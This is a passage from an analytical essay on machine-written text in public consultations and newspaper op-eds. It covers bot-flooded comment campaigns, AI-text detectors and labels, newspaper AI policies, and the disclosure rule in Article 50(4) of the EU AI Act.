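Some of the largest distortions of public consultations needed no persuasive writing. In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on restricting vapes and received 118,756 responses. Officials identified 76% of them as fraudulent, according to a press report on University of Edinburgh research that Black (2026) quotes in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* Bots had mostly ticked the multiple-choice answers that opposed the restrictions. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If all the fraudulent responses opposed them, a simple count would have shown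 only about 19% in favour.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the number of comments on an American regulation without a bot. The form on the government's website asked how many people a comment represented and added any number up to 999,999 to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and saw the count rise from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a different proposal, about research grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

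Officials can correct for such tricks once they know about them. The British government's response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, counts nearly 28,000 responses, roughly the total without the bot submissions. Machine-written text helps a campaign mainly by making such submissions harder to detect and remove. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments in a public consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Brookings reports that only 6% were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, so the manipulation was easy to find. A language model could have worded every comment differently, a technique that Daepp and colleagues call "AIPasta".

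Federal law is another reason to doubt that the number of comments matters. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments for the US government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies are supposed to consider the substance of each distinct argument, so an official who follows this rule has no reason to give three points more weight because 20,000 letters repeat them.

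But she still has to read the letters to find out that they make the same three points. At two minutes each, reading 20,000 letters takes 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Software can group similar letters, but a campaign can ask a model for more varied arguments or for invented details that sound like local knowledge. Elected boards and legislators can also give weight to the number of letters, and large totals attract press coverage, which may affect officials who never read any of them.

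Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on opinion polls and public meetings. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and nobody can improve their side's result by writing more letters. However, a poll gives the person whose house stands beside a proposed road the same weight as someone who has never heard of it. A poll can replace the count of letters, but it can't replace what officials learn from reading them about who is affected and how.

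### If both sides flood equally

Two campaigns with equal budgets and equally good models that take opposite sides of an issue don't necessarily cancel out and leave everything as it was.

The effect on public opinion depends on who reads what. If everyone reads one article from each side, the average opinion should hardly move. But people tend to follow accounts and newspapers they agree with. In the simple model from the discussion of familiar issues, existing knowledge weighs nine times as much as one article. A reader at 80 who sees only an article arguing for 100 therefore moves to 82, and a reader at 20 who sees only an article arguing for 0 moves to 18. The average is still 50, but the gap between the two readers grows from 60 points to 64. Bai's finding that machine-written messages worked better on people who were already sympathetic fits this pattern.

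For public comments, an equal flood helps whichever side has less real support. Suppose that 10,000 people comment on a rule, and 70% of them oppose it. Each campaign then adds the same number of fake comments:

| Fake comments from each side | Total comments | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 45,000 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 495,000 | 1,000,000 | 50.2% |

The opponents' lead is 4,000 comments in every row. An official who knew the two floods were exactly equal could subtract them and recover the true opinion. In practice she can't know this, and in the last row a difference of less than 1% between the floods could explain the whole lead.

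The net neutrality consultation came fairly close to this situation. An organised campaign against the rules submitted more than 8 million comments, while a single college student who supported them used a script to submit about 7 million.

A side that expects to lose an honest count therefore gains from submitting masses of fake comments, even if its opponents do the same. It may gain even if investigators expose the fake comments, because officials then trust all comments less, including the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some campaigns may welcome exposure for this reason. They also warn that people could dismiss genuine critics as bots.

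### An honest author with AI, and a fake persona without it

A legislator might receive two letters opposing a new road. The first is from Maria, who lives beside the route. She writes badly, so she gives a language model her reasons, checks the draft and signs it. A consultant pays a student to write the second in the name of an invented local resident. The student is a good writer and writes every word himself.

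The student's letter misleads the legislator more than Maria's does, because it leads him to count a resident who doesn't exist, and it would do so however it was written. Maria is a real resident who opposes the road. The human-written emails in Kreps and Kriner's experiment were likewise no more genuine than GPT-3's, because students had written them to argue assigned positions.

Maria's letter isn't a perfect guide to her opinion either. The legislator can no longer judge how much she cares from its length and polish, and the model may have made her sound more extreme than she is. But Maria is a real person, and the legislator could correct these errors about the strength of her view by asking her a few questions. A letter or call to the student's invented resident would, at best, get no answer.

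Cheap text makes both kinds of letter more common. People who lack time or do not write the local language well could benefit, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed AI tools might broaden civic participation. The consultant can replace the student with a model and invent a thousand residents instead of one.

An AI-text detector would flag Maria's letter and pass the student's, while checking that each sender exists would do the reverse. The identity check would also pass most of the responses from the Philip Morris tool, since real customers presumably sent them. The Commission would still have to decide how much weight to give thousands of real people submitting a company's arguments.

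## Disclosure, labels and editorial responsibility

A newspaper can label an opinion article as machine-written, or it can rely on the named author and the editor to take responsibility for it. Readers would hardly need a label if they could recognise machine-written text themselves. If newspapers can't tell which authors used AI, labels will appear mainly on articles whose authors admit it.

### Whether readers can tell

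Most people do little better than guess when asked whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Participants in a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues could not reliably tell the two apart. *LLM or Human?* (2026) recounts that people relied on plausible but misleading cues, such as assuming that personal pronouns meant a human author. Models also write in the first person, as GPT-3 often did in its op-ed for The Guardian. Even researchers who review papers on human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI had written an abstract.

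More recent experiments gave similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news passages on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The ratings of machine and human passages overlapped almost completely, and text from small models with 7 billion parameters passed as human about as well as text from GPT-4o. However, about 98% of the passages were machine-written, so the comparison depends on few human ones. People's accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 passages and declined after about 30, which would matter to editors with many submissions to read.

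Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) recognised false machine-written passages as machine-written 58.6% of the time, but truthful ones only 44.6% of the time. They may have treated falsehood as a sign of AI. If so, an editor who corrects the facts in a machine-written op-ed also makes it harder for readers to tell that a machine wrote it. The models in both experiments are old, and readers may since have learned some typical AI phrasing, so these figures may not hold today.

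Yet newspaper readers did spot several of the disputed columns of 2026, because a column has many readers and only one of them has to notice. If one reader in 1,000 can recognise AI text, a column with 10,000 readers will have about ten who can, and any of them can post a detector's result. Likewise, if one reader in 1,000 wrongly suspects a human-written column with as many readers, its author will face about ten accusers.

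### Where detectors fail

AI-text detectors vary widely in quality. Futurism mentions one that rated a passage from *Frankenstein* as 100% AI-generated. The best ones now rarely make such mistakes. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors and general-purpose language models on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Bradley Emi of Pangram co-wrote the paper.

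The results are worse when a person and a model both contributed. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's ideas (what its author decided to say) from its prose (the words used to say it). Either can come from a person or a model. The table shows how often two specialised detectors and Claude Fable 5.2 were right in a sample of 860 documents.

| Ideas | Prose | Pangram 4.1 on prose | ProseLens on prose | Claude Fable 5.2 on prose | Claude Fable 5.2 on ideas |
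|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Human | AI | Not scored | 48.2% | 81.2% | 99.3% |
| AI | Human | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Prose was hardest to classify when a model had rewritten or polished a person's text. Desai and colleagues count any such text as AI prose, however light the editing. In one set of documents, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 16 words in an 800-word op-ed. The detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these documents. Some of the other detectors' apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as AI text. An editor who relies on a detector also adopts its definition of AI text, perhaps without knowing what it is.

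The definition matters most to people who write their own text and use AI to tidy it. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that detectors may lead others to accuse these people of having AI write everything. It cites an analysis that classed 10.86% of articles on the blogs of large American companies as AI-generated, although some of the writers may have used AI only to make their articles more readable.

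A contributor can also ask a chatbot for an argument and then write the column herself. A detector that examines only prose would probably pass this column, because a person wrote the words. Fable correctly identified the source of the ideas in 98% of such texts, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. These texts were stories, and opinion articles may be harder to classify. Models tend to choose common arguments, so a detector could mistake a common argument that a person thought of unaided for one from a chatbot.

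### What a label does to persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed people messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, some saw a label saying that a person had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

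An experiment with office emails gave a different result. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), analysed the answers of 232 office workers, who read four exchanges in which one employee asked another for advice. Before and after each exchange, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee asking for advice was to follow it. For half of the participants, the advice ended with the words "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People had written all the emails, so any difference between the two groups came from the label.

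Emails without the label raised the estimates by about 7 points more than labelled ones. The sender and the argument mattered more than the label. A reliable sender added about 21 points compared with an unreliable one, and a strong argument added about 19 points compared with a weak one. The label did not significantly change either effect. By these figures, a labelled email from a reliable colleague would still raise the estimates by about 14 points more than an unlabelled one from an unreliable colleague.

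Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in participants' own opinions, while Karabelnicoff and Madsen asked participants to predict what somebody else would do. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments, since people may expect others to distrust AI more than they themselves do.

Readers also had different reasons to care about who wrote each text. They can judge an argument for a policy without knowing who made it, but the value of a colleague's advice depends partly on his judgement, and the label may suggest that he put in less effort. Op-eds use both argument and the writer's own judgement. A label would probably matter little on a column that sets out published evidence about smoking, and more on one that relies on a famous investor's instinct for the bond market.

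*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Participants found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the human was described as an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice. Readers may therefore think less of an author labelled as AI and still be persuaded.

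On this evidence, labels would do little to protect readers from persuasion by an influence campaign, but an honest author who uses one might still lose some respect. A contributor who expects that, and knows that detectors often miss polished text, has a reason not to disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues found that disclosure is rare in American newspapers.

When so few authors disclose, the absence of a label means almost nothing. Suppose that 16% of guest columns contain AI text, as in Albergotti's count, and that 5% of those carry a label. The share of unlabelled columns that contain AI text is then

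(0.16 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.16 × 0.05) ≈ 15.3%

A reader who sees no label should lower her estimate of the chance that an article contains AI text from 16% to 15.3%. Newspapers print few such labels, so if she assumes they label all AI text, she will wrongly conclude that unlabelled articles contain none.

### The rules newspapers set

After The Wall Street Journal defended Druckenmiller's op-ed in August 2026, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who replied would follow the Journal. Editors with looser rules may have been less willing to reply.

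Newspapers' rules differ in how much AI help they allow. USA Today accepts AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. The Los Angeles Times lets outside contributors use AI for research and reporting but does not accept AI-generated text. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants opinions "crafted and honed by humans". Helen Jung of The Oregonian would not let AI generate the argument or the draft. But she thinks it would be hard to justify banning ordinary contributors from polishing their writing with it, since newspapers already publish ghostwritten op-eds.

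Editors broadly agree that contributors should not submit articles whose argument and wording both come from a model. They disagree about articles in which a model has put a person's argument into words, and detectors are also least reliable on these. The Journal's test is whether the argument is the author's own, which avoids the detection problem but requires editors to find out where the ideas came from.

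Editors admit they can't fully enforce their rules. Megan Schrader of The Denver Post screens letters and columns with Grammarly's detector and is certain the paper has published AI text without knowing it. Jung has tried detectors on submissions and does not find them especially reliable. Brandon McGinley, who used to edit the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's editorial pages, said his team of two went by "gut".

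Asking contributors to promise that they did not use AI has a weakness too, because a politician could sincerely make that promise even if an aide had drafted her article with a chatbot. The newspaper would have to ask who wrote the draft as well as how. The news site New York Focus ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which detected some AI text in most of them.

### What Article 50(4) requires

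Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, requires "deployers" to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are people or organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

Apart from certain uses in law enforcement, the only exemption requires both that the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and that a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content".

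The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Texts published earlier need no label. The EU gave some AI companies until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, but that delay did not apply to the publication of articles.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a text can inform the public by communicating opinions as well as facts, and that public interest includes politics, health, the economy and anything else that may be relevant to public debate. The rule therefore covers nearly every op-ed.

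The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by somebody with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. Correcting grammar, having another AI do the review, or merely having an editorial policy does not count. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and should be easy for readers to identify and contact.

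These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. On its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, the Commission now describes them as adopted and offers the other language versions.

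### A lightly checked op-ed

Suppose the head of a pension fund has a chatbot write a column in favour of a higher retirement age and sends it to a German newspaper under her own name. An editor corrects the grammar, cuts a paragraph and publishes it without checking any of its figures.

The newspaper holds editorial responsibility for the column, which meets that condition. But nobody has examined the column's substance, so the exemption does not apply and the column needs a label.

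Who has to provide the label is less clear. The fund's head used AI in her work, so she or the fund is the deployer. The newspaper received a finished text and had no authority over how she used AI, so under the guidelines it probably isn't a deployer. The legal duty then falls on the contributor, but she may not know whether the editor checked her figures, and the newspaper controls the page where the label would appear. The Commission expects deployers in such cases to take reasonable steps, such as making agreements with whoever distributes the text. In practice, she would have to tell the editor that she used AI and ask for a label.

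Suppose instead that the editor checks every figure and asks for sources. The exemption then applies, and nobody has to tell readers that a machine wrote the column, even if the fund's head had no argument until the chatbot supplied one. Under USA Today's rule, the column would be unacceptable no matter how well the editor checked it. The EU's exemption rewards checking, which readers probably need more than a label, but it does nothing to ensure that the argument is the author's.

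Most established newspapers will rarely need labels. The EU's voluntary code of practice lets media companies use their existing review procedures to qualify for the exemption, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but they still have to review each article. A retired teacher who used a chatbot to write the same column, unpaid and as a private citizen, would probably have no duty under the Act.

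### A sham news site

A website that imitates a news outlet and publishes machine-written articles that nobody reads first clearly fails the test. The Commission gives a similar example of a site that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate human review. Invented editors can't hold legal responsibility either. Operators outside the EU are covered if they direct their articles at European readers, as Storm-1516's French-language sites did.

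The rule is hard to enforce. Anyone with grounds to think a site has broken it can complain to a national authority, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). But the authority must first identify the site's operator, then collect the fine from someone who may be in Russia. Web hosts and social media platforms that only carry the articles are not deployers, so they don't have to add the label. The fines are a more realistic threat to a marketing firm in Europe that runs campaigns for hire.

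The machine-readable marks won't close this gap, because some campaigns apparently run their own modified copies of a model and can probably leave the marks out.

A more careful operator could comply with the law and still deceive readers. Suppose a government secretly pays a company to run the site. The company prints its name and address and employs a real editor, who checks the facts and rejects false articles. The published articles are accurate but always favour that government. The site seems to meet both conditions, so its machine-written articles need no label. If the company hired freelancers to write the articles, as Peace Data did, Article 50(4) would not apply. Either way, Article 50(4) does not require the company to say who is paying, though other laws may.

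### A label or a responsible author

Some journalists think the author's responsibility matters more than a label. Kennedy quotes Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, as saying that readers probably have a rough idea of how public officials and chief executives produce their op-eds, so disclosure matters less for those pieces, even when AI is involved. But Tofel says editors should know who or what wrote a piece and make sure that the person who signs it "stands behind every word".

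There are good reasons for this. A false figure does the same damage whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a named author can correct it. A simple AI label would also be the same for a contributor who had AI polish a few sentences and one who had it write the whole column. Labelling AI but not ghostwriters would favour people who can afford staff over, for example, a nurse who writes in her second language and uses a chatbot to improve her English.

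But readers are more likely to expect ghostwriting from politicians and chief executives than from a psychotherapist or a professor. Authors can also be held responsible too late. Mario Voigt's article, which contained untraceable quotations, stayed online for months. An author can also sincerely endorse a text that misrepresents her, as many of Röttger's writers did.

Kennedy would require newspapers to disclose both ghostwriters and AI when, say, a chief executive signs an op-ed. He thinks this would weaken the argument in readers' eyes, and that it should if the author couldn't be bothered to write it. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that readers might believe the label and still be persuaded. Honesty is therefore a better reason for disclosure. A byline implies that the person named did the thinking and chose the words, and readers are entitled to know when that is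 untrue, even if knowing doesn't change their minds.

The Financial Times' note on Ricardo Hausmann's column explained what the AI had done, which is far more informative than the label "AI-generated". Newspapers could ask every contributor who or what supplied the argument and the wording, and print the answer if it was mostly someone or something other than the contributor. Some contributors would lie, but an editor who found out could remove the article for the false statement, which is much easier to defend than removing it because of an AI detector's score.
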